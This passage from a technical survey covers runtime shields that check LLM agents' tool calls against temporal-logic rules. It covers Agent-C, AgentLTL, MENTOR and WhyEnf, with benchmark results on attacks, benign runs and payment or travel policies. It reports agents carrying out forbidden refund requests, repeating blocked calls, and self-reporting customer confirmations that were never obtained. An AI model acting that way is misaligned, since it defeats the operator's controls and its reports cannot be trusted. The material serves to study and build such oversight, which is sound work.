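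tells them apart. A payee becomes known by appearing in a sender or recipient field, not merely somewhere in a text. A similar rule for emails requires the address to have appeared in a directory field, such as the list of participants in a meeting.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| any financial action | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
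| any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The narrower rules fire on a subset of the same runs, so a fall in both rates is expected, but the benign rate fell much faster. Although the benign samples are tiny, the effect persists in the runs of all the models in AgentDojo's collection, where the payee condition cleared 75 of 700 benign banking runs and the email condition cleared 37 of 1,376 benign office runs. A rule that flags a quarter of ordinary banking tasks is still too strict for a shield that blocks calls, since people do pay new payees. It would suit a shield that asks the user instead. Any rule about history also depends on a trustworthy record.

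A replay also can't show what an agent does after a call is refused. Agent-C and AgentLTL, two systems that check calls before they run, have been tested with live agents.

### Agent-C: a solver call for each tool call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a shield whose rules combine five predicates. *Forall* puts a condition on every call of a tool, and *Exists* requires at least one call that meets a condition. *Before* requires an earlier call of another tool, *After* a later one, and *Seq* requires one call followed by another. With "and", "or" and "not", they cover two of the five payment rules directly, if confirmations and revocations enter the run as tool calls:

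- amount cap: Forall(pay(p, a), a ≤ 500)
- revoked payee: not Seq(revoke(p), True, pay(q, a), p = q)

"True" means that the rule applies to every revocation.

The last confirmed payee is harder. Before(pay(q, a), True, confirm(p), p = q) requires some earlier confirmation of the payee, but not the latest one. Each predicate relates at most two calls, and the rule involves three: the payment, the confirmation, and any other confirmation in between. Compare these runs, in which all amounts are equal:

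confirm(Bo) · pay(Bo) · confirm(Ada) · confirm(Bo) · pay(Bo)

confirm(Bo) · pay(Bo) · confirm(Ada) · pay(Bo) · confirm(Bo) · pay(Bo)

The second run breaks the rule with its extra payment in the middle. But every call before the first payment to Bo also comes before the extra payment, and every call after the last payment also comes after the extra one, so no combination of the five predicates can distinguish the runs.

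Agent-C avoids such limits by allowing rules to depend on the state of the tools. If the developer of the payment tool supplies a function that returns the last confirmed payee, the rule becomes a simple comparison. Rules can also use the results of earlier calls. In one example from Kamath and colleagues, the agent may look up an order only after identifying the customer, and the customer's ID must match that of the order's owner in the database.

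Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic with quantifiers over positions in the run. For example, *before* becomes "for every position t with the restricted call, there is an earlier position t′ with the required call". When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds a statement for each position so far, including the proposed one, and leaves later positions open. The solver Z3 then searches for a way to complete the run that satisfies all the rules, and Agent-C allows the call only if Z3 finds one. No solver can decide every formula of this kind, so Z3 may not finish within its limit of two minutes per check. A timeout can therefore block a legitimate call but can't let a forbidden one through.

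#### Writing the call again

When Agent-C rejects a call, the model has to write a different one. With an open-weight model, Agent-C controls generation, so it can go back to the start of the tool name, make the rejected text less likely and let the model continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose the necessary probabilities, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole answer and prompts again. If several attempts fail, the model receives an error message with possible reasons.

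Kamath and colleagues compared going back with prompting again, using Qwen3-8B, an open model, on τ-bench's retail tasks. When going back, the model used 4,156 input tokens per call and completed 42% of the tasks. When prompted again, it used 5,437 and completed 37%.

#### Results on τ-bench

The Agent-C evaluation used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. It measured conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent followed all the rules, and utility, the share it completed while following them. With Agent-C, every model had 100% conformance.

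| Domain | Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without | Utility with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| retail | Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| retail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| retail | GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| airline | Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| airline | GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

They also wrote 17 tasks per domain in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to PayPal for an order paid by credit card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 29% of the retail tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in either domain.

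Agent-C's 100% is less informative than it looks, because Kamath and colleagues checked the finished runs against the same rules that Agent-C enforces. They prove that Agent-C never allows a call that breaks these rules, so a correct implementation has to score 100%, even if its runs violate a policy requirement that nobody wrote as a rule. ContrAgent's 98%, by contrast, came from labels in the benchmark itself.

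Confirmations are the weakest point because the agent reports them itself. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed, and the rules require the agent to call it before each change that needs the customer's consent. If the model misreads the customer's answer or never asks, it can still call action_confirmed, and the run will conform to the rules.

Utility is the more independent measure, because τ-bench determines whether the agent completed the task. But utility excludes tasks completed with a violation, so part of the gain comes from runs that would have reached the customer's goal without enforcement. The gains are also small for the strongest models. The abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 gives lower averages than the 2025 version, but the improvement is still about three percentage points, from 66.1%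 to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. All these models date from 2025. Newer ones probably break fewer rules on their own, which would leave less to gain, though the guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

Agent-C made the tasks slower. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without any guardrail.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the retail rules from the policy text, an example and a list of the available state functions. Qwen3-8B achieved the same conformance and utility with these rules as with the handwritten ones. However, at least one generated rule appears to be looser. The handwritten rule for get_user_details requires the requested account to belong to the customer who has just identified themselves, while the generated rule only requires that someone has identified themselves. A conformance test against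 the generated rules would not reveal this difference.

### AgentLTL: checking the run so far

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use one set of rules to score finished runs, to block calls and to train models. Their language is LTL over finite runs, with built-in tests for whether, in what order and how often the agent called certain tools. Quantifiers range over values that a small program extracts from the run. The rule "the agent processes every number on the list" becomes

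∀x ∈ numbers: CalledWith(tool_b, {i: x})

If the list tool returned 8, 2 and 46, the checker replaces the formula with three separate statements and tests each one.

AgentLTL checks each proposed call against the safety rules before the call runs, but it checks liveness rules, such as the one above, only after the run ends. If an agent stops before doing something a liveness rule requires, the violation appears only in the score.

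Elkoussy and Perez tested seven open-weight models on twelve kinds of procedure, such as "get a list, call one tool for even numbers and another for odd ones, then add up the results". The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like tool_a. A program computes a reference run for each task and derives the rules from it. "Compliance" is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies. The "block-and-warn" setting blocks a violating call and tells the model why, but allows the call if the model immediately repeats it exactly. The "soft-block" setting has no such exception and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

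| Model | Compliance: none / warn / soft-block | Correct answers: none / warn / soft-block |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 / 0.72 / 0.62 | 33% / 30% / 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 / 0.96 / 0.88 | 51% / 91% / 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 / 0.83 / 0.80 | 43% / 40% / 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 / 0.87 / 0.53 | 56% / 79% / 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 / 0.90 / 0.94 | 99% / 84% / 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 / 0.82 / 0.74 | 94% / 71% / 64% |
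| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 / 0.89 / 0.72 | 83% / 77% / 60% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. Elkoussy and Perez also report that it raised accuracy by about two percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Accuracy rose for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and fell for the other five. Under soft-block, accuracy fell for all seven. Ending a run early also lowers compliance, because the agent never makes the remaining required calls.

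The rules may explain part of the loss. They prescribe the order of calls in the reference run, but the tools have no side effects, so a different order often gives the same answer. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 94% of the tasks while following the full prescribed order in only 15% of its runs. With block-and-warn, it followed the order in 66% of its runs and solved 71% of the tasks. An agent may therefore solve fewer tasks if its shield's rules are stricter than their purpose requires. The results are less informative about payments, where a wrong call does damage that the agent can't undo.

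### Argument values and free text

All three systems can compare an argument with a value that nobody listed in advance, but they offer different tests.

| System | Tests on the current call | Comparison with earlier calls |
|---|---|---|
| MonPoly in the replay | the class of the tool | same payee or same address |
| Agent-C | order, arithmetic and string functions | arguments and results of earlier calls, and facts from the tools' databases |
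| AgentLTL | exact match, or a function the user writes | equality with values from the run, or a function the user writes |

The tools handle the approved total differently. MonPoly can add up the payments itself, although the replay didn't use this feature. Agent-C needs a state function that returns the sum, because its predicates relate only two calls. In AgentLTL, the user has to write the whole check as a function, so the rule can't be analyzed automatically, as with Sapien's Python functions.

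None of these policies can assess what a text means. Kekatos and colleagues estimate that about 29% of the STAC attacks are harmful because of content, such as a harmful message or misplaced trust in a tool's result. Their rules can detect at most that the agent sent something. Most unsafe R-Judge records are also harmful because of content, such as bad advice, which helps explain the low detection rate on R-Judge. When an agent under Agent-C answers in plain text, the solver checks only whether any required calls are still missing.

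Elkoussy and Perez go a little further and require every file, function or other identifier named in the agent's final answer to occur in a file that the agent has read. They tested this rule on 160 questions about where 16 public Python projects define certain functions and classes. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of its answers satisfied the rule, probably because the model knew the projects from its training. Names are easy to extract and compare, but the rule doesn't check whether a sentence about them is true, and "I don't know" satisfies the rule because that answer contains no names. A language model used as a judge found support for only 6.4% of the answers, whereas 20.9% satisfied the rule.

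## When blocking the bad call is enough, and when a shield must look ahead

Sapien and AgentLTL check a proposed call against the calls before it, but neither checks before each call whether the agent can still meet every rule afterwards. For many rules, checking the earlier calls is enough, and a shield that solved a game in advance would make the same decisions.

### The case for simply blocking

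The argument has three premises:

1. Whether an event breaks a rule depends only on that event and the run before it.
2. The shield sees every event that could break a rule before it takes effect, and can refuse it.
3. Refusing a call never breaks a rule.

If all three hold, a monitor that refuses each rule-breaking call is a correct shield. The empty run satisfies the rules. If the run so far satisfies them and the next event would break one, the shield refuses that event, and the run still satisfies the rules after the refusal. By induction, no run breaks a rule, whatever the agent, the user and the tools do.

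Such a shield is also permissive, because it refuses only calls that would break a rule immediately. It can always keep refusing calls, so every state that a run can reach without a violation is in the winning region, and no synthesis is needed. The shield tests only concrete values, so the infinite alphabet adds no overhead beyond the monitor's memory.

Four of the five payment rules meet the premises, separately and together. These are the amount cap, last confirmed payee, revoked payee and approved total rules. They forbid only payments, and neither a refusal nor a message from the user can break them.

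*Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić) describes how to turn a monitor such as MonPoly into a shield of this kind. A program saves the monitor's state before each step and feeds the monitor the proposed events. If the monitor reports a violation, the program restores the saved state and feeds in only the events that the program could not have prevented. Saving and reloading the state is slow. Their tool, EnfPoly, avoids this and ran 4 to 20 times faster in their tests.

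### Where the premises fail

When a rule requires the agent to act, blocking a call can itself break the rule. Suppose the amount cap and promised payment rules both apply, and the agent promises Ada a payment, reads its balance twice and then proposes pay(Ada, 600). Allowing the call breaks the cap, but blocking it breaks the promise, because a blocked proposal counts as a call and this was the third and last call in which the agent could pay. A shield could satisfy both rules by replacing the call with pay(Ada, 500), but a shield that can only block can't do this, and it can't make an idle agent pay either. To be sure of keeping the promised payment rule, it would have to refuse every promise.

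Blocking alone can also leave the task unfinished. Anand and colleagues tested AgentSpec, a shield that enforces written rules, on a travel task in which the customer asks for business class but the company's manual allows only economy. AgentSpec blocked the business booking in 13 of 20 runs but gave the agent no alternative, and in 5 runs the agent booked no flight.

Rules about tool results are hard to enforce because the shield receives a result only after the call. Suppose the balance reported after a payment must never be negative. By the time the shield receives a negative balance, the payment has already gone through. The shield must instead check the payment before allowing it, for example by requiring that the amount be at most the last balance read. This protects the account only if nobody else withdraws money between that reading and the payment.

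A real-time deadline can expire without any tool call. If the agent must delete a customer's data within 30 days of a request but stops working, the shield has no bad call to block.

### A promise to a payee whom the user revokes

The revoked payee rule meets the premises, but the promised payment rule doesn't. The conflict between them shows why a shield sometimes has to look several steps ahead. In this run, the shield blocks only calls that would immediately break a rule.

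| Step | Event | Revoked payee rule | Promised payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the agent calls promise(Ada) | kept | payment due within three calls |
| 2 | the user sends revoke(Ada) | forbids all payments to Ada from now on | payment still due |
| 3 | the agent proposes pay(Ada, 50), and the shield blocks it | kept | two calls left |
| 4 | the agent calls read_balance() | kept | one call left |
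| 5 | the agent proposes pay(Ada, 50) | broken if the call goes through | broken if the shield blocks it |

The violation comes at step 5, but the run is a bad prefix from step 2 on. The shield can't refuse step 2, because the user can revoke anybody at any time. It could have prevented the violation only by refusing promise(Ada) in step 1, when Ada was an ordinary payee.

In the game from the first section, every promise is a losing move because the user can revoke the payee right afterwards. A correct shield therefore refuses every promise, which makes the promise tool useless.

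An assumption about the user can change this. If the user never revokes a payee while a promise to them is open, the shield can allow promises to everyone not yet revoked, as long as it can make the payment itself at the deadline. A weaker assumption, that no revocation can arrive between a promise and the next call, is also enough. It may hold in the many programs that run an agent's calls in one turn and read the user's messages only when the turn is over. Under this assumption, the shield can let promise(Ada) through and require the next call to be a payment to Ada, replacing any other call with pay(Ada, 1).

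If the assumption turns out to be false, the guarantee is gone and the shield has to break one of the rules. Breaking the promise is probably better, because a payment to a revoked payee may be impossible to recover. It is safer to write that choice into the rule, as the exception suggested in the first section:

G ∀p (ONCE[3,3] promise(p) → (ONCE[0,2] ∃a pay(p, a)) ∨ ONCE revoke(p))

As before, the clock counts calls. With this version the shield can block the payment in step 5 and both rules hold.

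### Which events a shield controls

The general theory of what a monitor can enforce began in computer security. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterised the policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a system run. Only safety properties can be enforced this way, as Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result. Schneider's monitors stop the whole system at the first attempted violation, which for an agent would mean ending the session.

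An enforceable rule must be a safety property, but some safety properties can't be enforced. Hublet and colleagues give the example of a system that controls doors and has sensors for knocking. "Nobody ever knocks" is a safety property, but the system can't stop people knocking. They therefore divide events into suppressable ones, which an enforcer can prevent, causable ones, which it can bring about, and the rest, which it can only observe. A rule is enforceable if, whenever the run so far obeys it, the enforcer can respond to any new events by removing suppressable ones and adding causable ones so that the extended run obeys it too. A program must also be able to check whether a run obeys the rule.

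For the payment agent, pay and promise are suppressable. Confirmations, revocations, approvals and tool results are only observable. Whether pay is also causable depends on whether the firm wants a shield that can spend money by itself.

Hublet and colleagues prove that no program can decide in general whether a rule is enforceable, even for rules that never refer to the future. Their proof assumes that some suppressable event has at least two arguments and that some event is only observable, and the payment agent meets both conditions. But some rules can be recognized as enforceable from their form. These rules have the form "never ψ", where ψ describes a violation and always contains something the enforcer can change, either a suppressable event that is present or a causable event that is absent. Hublet and colleagues call such formulas guarded. Every rule of this form is enforceable if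 ψ does not depend on the future, and every enforceable rule of the kind they study is equivalent to one in this form.

| Rule | What counts as a violation | How the enforcer removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount cap | pay(p, a) ∧ a > 500 | block the payment |
| Last confirmed payee | pay(p, a) ∧ ¬((¬∃q confirm(q)) SINCE confirm(p)) | block the payment |
| Revoked payee | pay(p, a) ∧ ONCE revoke(p) | block the payment |
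| Approved total | pay(p, a), and the sum since the latest approval exceeds it | block the payment |
| Promised payment | ONCE[3,3] promise(p) ∧ ¬ONCE[0,2] ∃a pay(p, a) | make a payment |

The last formula has no visible guard. But if p has received no payment in the last three calls, then p is not receiving one dollar now, so we can add ¬pay(p, 1) to the formula without changing its meaning. The formula is then guarded as long as pay is causable.

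To enforce all five rules, pay would have to be both suppressable and causable. The theorem excludes this, and step 5 in the table of Ada's run shows why. To satisfy the revoked payee rule, the enforcer removes the payment to Ada. That breaks the promise, so it adds the payment back, which breaks the revoked payee rule again. Hublet and colleagues describe the same endless loop for a rule that requires an event to be both present and absent. EnfPoly accepts an event that is both suppressable and causable only if the formula uses it in just one of those roles.

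### Acting before a deadline

An enforcer that only reacts to events can't meet a deadline if no event occurs. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues) presents WhyEnf, a tool that can also cause events just before each clock tick. In the paper's example, a user asks on day 10 for some data to be deleted, and the rule allows 30 days. WhyEnf stores this duty and recalculates the remaining time each day. If day 40 arrives and the system hasn't deleted the data, WhyEnf causes the deletion before the day ends. In tests using rules from European data protection law and a log of 5,630 events over 515 days, WhyEnf enforced every rule that the original study had been able to monitor.

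WhyEnf checks a formula's structure before the run to find out whether it can enforce the formula. It can make "A and B" true only if it can make both A and B true, but to make "A and B" false it only needs to be able to make one of them false. It can guarantee "eventually B" only with a deadline, because otherwise it could postpone B forever. It may cause or suppress events with a given name, but not both.

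Applied to Ada's case, this check leads to the same conclusion as the game. We write the promise as a rule about the future:

G ∀p (promise(p) → F[1,3] ∃a pay(p, a))

WhyEnf can enforce this by causing the payment or by suppressing the promise. The revoked payee rule already requires pay to be suppressable, so suppressing the promise is the only option left. No payment has followed yet when a promise is made, so WhyEnf would suppress every promise, even in the run promise(Ada) · pay(Ada, 50), which keeps both rules. A transparent enforcer leaves such runs unchanged. No enforcer can be both correct and transparent for these two rules, because it has to allow or suppress the promise before it can observe whether the user revokes Ada.

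An enforcer that causes events over an infinite alphabet must also choose their arguments, a difficulty that finite alphabets don't have. If a rule leaves a value open, as "∃a pay(p, a)" does, WhyEnf's algorithm fills in 0. With the promised payment rule alone, it would pay Ada zero dollars, so the rule must specify an acceptable amount.

A rule can also require infinitely many events. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, give the example that whenever A(x) happens, A(x + 1) must happen, so a single event would force the enforcer to cause others without end. Their tool EnfGuard adds functions and sums, which the approved total needs, to the language. It rejects rules like this one by restricting the functions that may compute the arguments of caused events. In their benchmarks, its maximum rates were 1,000 to 10,000 events per second, far more than an agent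 produces.

### No general test for a dead end

We could find the bad prefix by hand in Ada's case. A general method would have to decide, for any rule and any run so far, whether the run can be continued so that the whole run obeys the rule. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach call this the prefix problem (*From propositional to first-order monitoring*, 2013). For ordinary LTL it is PSPACE-complete, as hard as deciding whether a formula can be satisfied.

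For first-order temporal logic, the prefix problem is undecidable. For any formula φ, the rule X φ says that φ holds from the next position on and puts no condition on the first position. After a single harmless call such as read_balance(), the run is therefore a bad prefix exactly if no run satisfies φ. A program that recognised bad prefixes could thus decide whether any given formula is contradictory, which no program can do for first-order temporal logic. Computing the winning region is at least as hard, because when the shield controls every event, it can still win exactly when the run so far is not a bad prefix.

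Bauer and colleagues therefore built a monitor that, like ContrAgent's, reports only real violations but may fail to detect when a violation becomes unavoidable. Agent-C's solver checks are subject to the same limit, which is why they have a two-minute timeout.

None of this matters for rules that meet the three premises, because the shield can always refuse everything from now on, so the answer to the prefix problem is always yes. The undecidability affects duties, but even there only a general method is impossible, and many individual rules are easy to analyse.

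### MENTOR: a finite game over tool names

MENTOR, by Anand and colleagues, makes the problem decidable by looking ahead only over tool names and leaving the other argument constraints to a separate check.

The running example is a travel manual. The agent must check the distance before any booking, may not book a flight for trips under 500 km, and must complete the requested booking before it ends the session. The offline part of MENTOR translates these requirements into LTL and then into a finite game in which the agent moves by calling tools and the environment moves by returning results. Each vertex represents what the rest of the run must still satisfy. From the game, MENTOR computes a strategy template that marks the unsafe and progressing tools at each vertex. Unsafe tools break a requirement, either immediately or unavoidably later, and progressing tools help to fulfil a requirement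 that is still open. At the start, both booking tools and the call that ends the session are unsafe, and the distance check is progressing.

To handle unboundedly many cities, MENTOR tracks a separate copy of the requirements for each route, much like trace slicing, so a distance check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. It passes constraints on the remaining arguments to Z3, such as the rule that the agent may book business class only if the customer gave an urgent reason and no economy seat was available. Z3 also computes the repaired calls that the agent receives as advice.

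Much of the information in a run is free text, so a language model, called the labeler, turns it into events. It converts the customer's request into a structured record with the origin, destination, class and urgency. For a tool result in plain language, it chooses one label, such as "at least 500 km", from a short list.

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR mainly on MANTRA, their own benchmark, with two domains adapted from τ²-bench. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed the benchmark's checks. AgentSpec used rules written by MENTOR's translation process, so the comparison doesn't depend on who wrote better rules.

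| Domain | Qwen3-8B: none / AgentSpec / MENTOR | Qwen3.6-27B: none / AgentSpec / MENTOR | GPT-5.4 mini: none / MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5: none / MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (47 tasks) | 62 / 71 / 80 | 72 / 84 / 79 | 72 / 82 | 76 / 78 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (43) | 48 / 54 / 78 | 67 / 66 / 77 | 71 / 77 | 71 / 80 |
| τ²-retail (57) | 31 / 47 / 53 | 46 / 51 / 49 | 39 / 53 | 29 / 41 |
| τ²-airline (44) | 46 / 51 / 75 | 63 / 60 / 67 | 47 / 65 | 67 / 67 |

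The standard errors are mostly five to seven points, so the gains for the small Qwen3-8B are clear, but several other gains are uncertain. AgentSpec did slightly better than MENTOR with Qwen3.6-27B in two domains.

A formally derived shield can still fall short of 100%, because the agent also has to finish the task, and some agents ignore the shield's advice. In one case, Llama 3.1 had to check an inventory before giving a patient food, but it repeated the blocked call and never made the suggested one. For open-weight models, MENTOR can also set the probability of unsafe tool names to zero during generation and raise the probability of progressing ones. Llama completed the task with this version. On MANTRA, after 25 tool calls, MENTOR stops refusing the call that ends the session, even if a duty is still open. This limit applies to its guarantee for duties but not to its guarantee against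 forbidden calls.

The results also depend heavily on which language models do the labeling and translate the manual into rules. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain with Qwen3-8B as the agent, all three runs of a task succeeded 80% of the time when GPT-4.1 was the labeler. This rate was 2% to 7% with five unmodified open-weight models as labelers, and 68% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on GPT-4.1's labels. In the Operations domain, Qwen3-8B's rate was 64% with rules from Claude Opus 5 and 34% with rules from Claude Sonnet.

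### Dead ends in the arguments

MENTOR's template shows which tools can still lead to a compliant end. It doesn't account for whether any arguments for those tools would pass the other checks, so it can show a compliant continuation when none exists.

Suppose the firm requires each payment to match the amount on the payee's invoice, and the cap of 500 dollars also applies. The agent has looked up Cy's invoice, which is for 900 dollars, and proposes promise(Cy). Judged by tool names alone, the promise is safe, because a call to pay can follow it. But the payment would have to be exactly 900 dollars and at most 500. After the promise, MENTOR would recommend pay as the progressing tool, and Z3 would reject every amount. The agent also couldn't end the session until it had used up its calls.

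In this case one more query would prevent the problem. Because the invoice is already known, the shield could use Z3 to check whether any amount satisfies both constraints before allowing the promise.

The separate copies cause a dead end that such a query misses. Suppose one dollar of the approved total is left, and the agent proposes promise(Ada) and then promise(Bo). The agent could pay one dollar to either payee, but not to both unless the user approves more money in time. Z3 would still find an amount for each, because each query covers only one payee and today's budget.

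To refuse the second promise, the shield has to track the budget inside the game, which requires synthesis over typed data.

The arguments also matter when measuring a shield. Anand and colleagues found that the scorer of SOP-Bench, a benchmark of company procedures, doesn't read the arguments of tool calls. In the benchmark's patient-registration domain, 68% of the runs counted as successful for unshielded Qwen3-8B registered the patient with values that contradicted earlier lookups. With MENTOR, no successful run contained such a contradiction, because one of MENTOR's rules compares the registration's arguments with the lookup results. That rule meets all three premises, so a monitor that only blocks could also have enforced it.

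## Shield synthesis for rules over numbers and other typed data

MENTOR can steer an agent into a dead end because its game covers only tool names, while a separate check handles the amounts. Shields for LTL modulo theories put the comparisons between numbers into the game itself. Rodríguez and colleagues build them with a technique called Boolean abstraction, which Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023), in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*, introduced to decide whether a rule over numbers is realizable. The method has four steps:

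1. Replace each comparison in the rule with a Boolean variable.
2. Work out, for every possible input, which combinations of truth values the shield can still produce, and group the inputs accordingly.
3. Solve the resulting finite game with an ordinary synthesis tool.
4. During the run, turn each Boolean answer back into a value with an SMT solver.

### From comparisons to a finite game

In the example from the first section, the environment picks an integer x in each step and the system answers with an integer y. As a formula, the rule is:

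G((x < 10 → X(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x))

Let s₀ stand for x < 10, s₁ for y > 9 and s₂ for y ≤ x. Since x ≥ 10 is the negation of s₀, the formula becomes

G((s₀ → X s₁) ∧ (¬s₀ → s₂))

This Boolean formula alone gives the shield too much power, because it lets the shield make s₁ and s₂ true in every step, even when x is 9 and no integer is both above 9 and at most 9. Rodríguez and Sánchez show that this can make an impossible rule look possible. In one example, y must be above 1 in the step after an x below 2, and y must be below x whenever x is 2 or more. The system easily wins the Boolean version, but over the integers the environment wins by playing 1 and then 2, because no integer lies between them. Over the real numbers the rule is realizable, since the system can always answer 1.5. For the same reason, a payment shield that is possible when amounts are in cents can be impossible when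 they must be whole dollars.

The second step repairs the formula by adding a description of what the shield can do. For our example, the table lists the combinations of s₁ and s₂ that some integer y can produce.

| Input | y > 9 and y ≤ x | y > 9 and y > x | y ≤ 9 and y ≤ x | y ≤ 9 and y > x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 8 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| x = 9 | no | yes | yes | no |
| x ≥ 10 | yes | yes | yes | no |

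To find these rows, the program goes through the conceivable patterns of "yes" and "no" and asks a solver whether any input fits. For the row "no, yes, yes, no", it asks whether there is an x for which some y satisfies the second combination, some y satisfies the third, and every y fails the other two. (Rodríguez and colleagues print the two lower classes as the overlapping ranges x < 10 and x < 9, but their definition gives the rows above.)

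The environment then gets one Boolean variable for each row. Exactly one of these variables is true in each step, and the shield must choose a combination marked "yes" in that variable's row. The synthesis tool receives these conditions as a formula, together with the Boolean version of the rule. The resulting game has two states. In the state "bound", the previous x was below 10, so y must now be above 9. In the state "free", there is no such requirement.

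| State | x ≤ 8 | x = 9 | x ≥ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | any y | any y | y ≤ x |
| bound | y ≥ 10 | y ≥ 10 | 10 ≤ y ≤ x |

Every cell allows at least one answer, so both states belong to the winning region and the rule is realizable. Rodríguez and Sánchez prove that a rule is realizable exactly when its Boolean version is. This holds because the rule depends only on the truth values of its comparisons, and two inputs in the same class allow the shield the same combinations of truth values, so every move in the infinite game has a counterpart in the finite one.

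Here is the shield on the run that Rodríguez and colleagues use.

| Step | State | x | Agent's y | Allowed | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free | 15 | 6 | up to 15 | 6 |
| 2 | free | 15 | 5 | up to 15 | 5 |
| 3 | free | 7 | 13 | anything | 13 |
| 4 | bound | 5 | 16 | 10 or more | 16 |
| 5 | bound | 10 | 11 | only 10 | 10 |

The shield intervenes once, in step 5, where y must be above 9 because of the 5 in the previous step and at most 10 because of the current 10.

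### A spending limit that nobody wrote

In that example, the shield never has to sacrifice anything now to stay safe later. With payments it may have to. Suppose an agent receives one bill of x dollars in each step and answers with a payment of y dollars. It must cover every bill of up to 250 dollars, while larger ones go to a person. The firm also wants a payment above 300 dollars to be followed by one of at most 200:

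G((x ≤ 250 → y ≥ x) ∧ (y > 300 → X(y ≤ 200)))

A payment of 350 dollars breaks neither part of this rule. But if the next bill is for 250 dollars, the agent has to pay at least 250 and at most 200, which is impossible. The state after the payment of 350 is therefore outside the winning region, and the shield has to limit every payment to 300 dollars, even though the rule doesn't state 300 as a cap.

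A monitor that only refuses calls would let the 350 payment through. The agent must cover the bill, so refusing a payment can break this rule, and the previous section's argument for simple blocking doesn't apply.

### One controller or the whole winning region

Rodríguez and colleagues propose two designs for the shield. The one that needs less computation uses a single winning strategy from the synthesis tool. This strategy is a controller that picks one combination of truth values for each state and input class. The shield keeps the agent's value if it produces that combination and otherwise uses the solver to find a value that does.

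Suppose the controller for the example always picks "y > 9 and y ≤ x" when x is at least 10, and "y > 9 and y > x" otherwise. This strategy is correct. On the run above, however, the shield now also replaces the legal values 6 and 5 in the first two steps, because the controller's choice allows only numbers from 10 to 15.

The other design uses the whole winning region, which contains every safe combination in every state, and intervenes only if the agent's value produces none of them. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that this design never changes an output that a single-controller shield would let through. They also note that it takes longer to compute and is harder to interpret. A single-controller shield can use any synthesis technique, including those that search directly for a small controller.

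With purely Boolean actions, the design that needs less computation would be pointless, because the shield would determine every action and the agent would be unnecessary. Over numbers, the agent can still choose within the combination, for example any amount from 10 to 15. This isn't enough for payments, because a shield that changes a legal payment of 6 dollars to 10 dollars does harm. The winning region is the better choice there, unless computing it takes too many resources.

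Using the winning region also allows better corrections. Suppose the game is in the state "free", x is 15, and the agent proposes 20. A controller that had picked "y ≤ 9 and y ≤ x" would return at most 9. With the winning region, the solver can compare the nearest value in each safe combination and return 15. An engineer can add other preferences, such as "at least 6 if possible", as soft constraints. The solver satisfies these only when the rule allows them, so they can't make the shield unsafe.

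#### Dropping input classes

A shortcut in the abstraction can also make the shield too strict by removing some of its options. In the table of combinations, an x of 8 or less leaves the shield every option that x = 9 leaves, and one more, so the environment gains nothing by playing 8 instead of 9. To decide whether the rule is realizable, we can therefore drop the row for x ≤ 8 and treat all these inputs like 9. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the answer stays the same as long as the abstraction keeps every row whose options don't include all those of another row.

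The shield remains correct, but it intervenes more often. If the input is 0 and the agent proposes 2 in the state "free", the proposal produces the combination "y ≤ 9 and y > x". This combination is harmless, but the row for 9 doesn't contain it, so the shield overrides the 2, for example with −1. To be as permissive as possible, a shield needs all the rows and the whole winning region.

#### What the theorems guarantee

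For both designs, Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the shield and the agent together satisfy the rule, whatever the agent proposes. The theorem for the winning region covers safety rules. The proofs don't depend on how the agent works, so they apply to a language model as much as to the trained control policies Rodríguez and colleagues had in mind. As with the solver checks on single calls, the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in extracting x, for example from an email.

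The condition on the theory in the first section is that a program can decide every formula of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, ...". It is needed for the solver queries that build the table. The integers with order and addition meet this condition, and so do the real numbers, even with multiplication. For these theories, Boolean abstraction always terminates, and realizability is decidable.

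### The cost of the abstraction

With n comparisons there are 2^n combinations of truth values. Each row of the table can contain any subset of them, so the plain algorithm checks all 2^(2^n) possible rows. By contrast, a symbolic automaton has at most 2^n minterms, because a minterm doesn't have to record what one player can still do after the other has moved.

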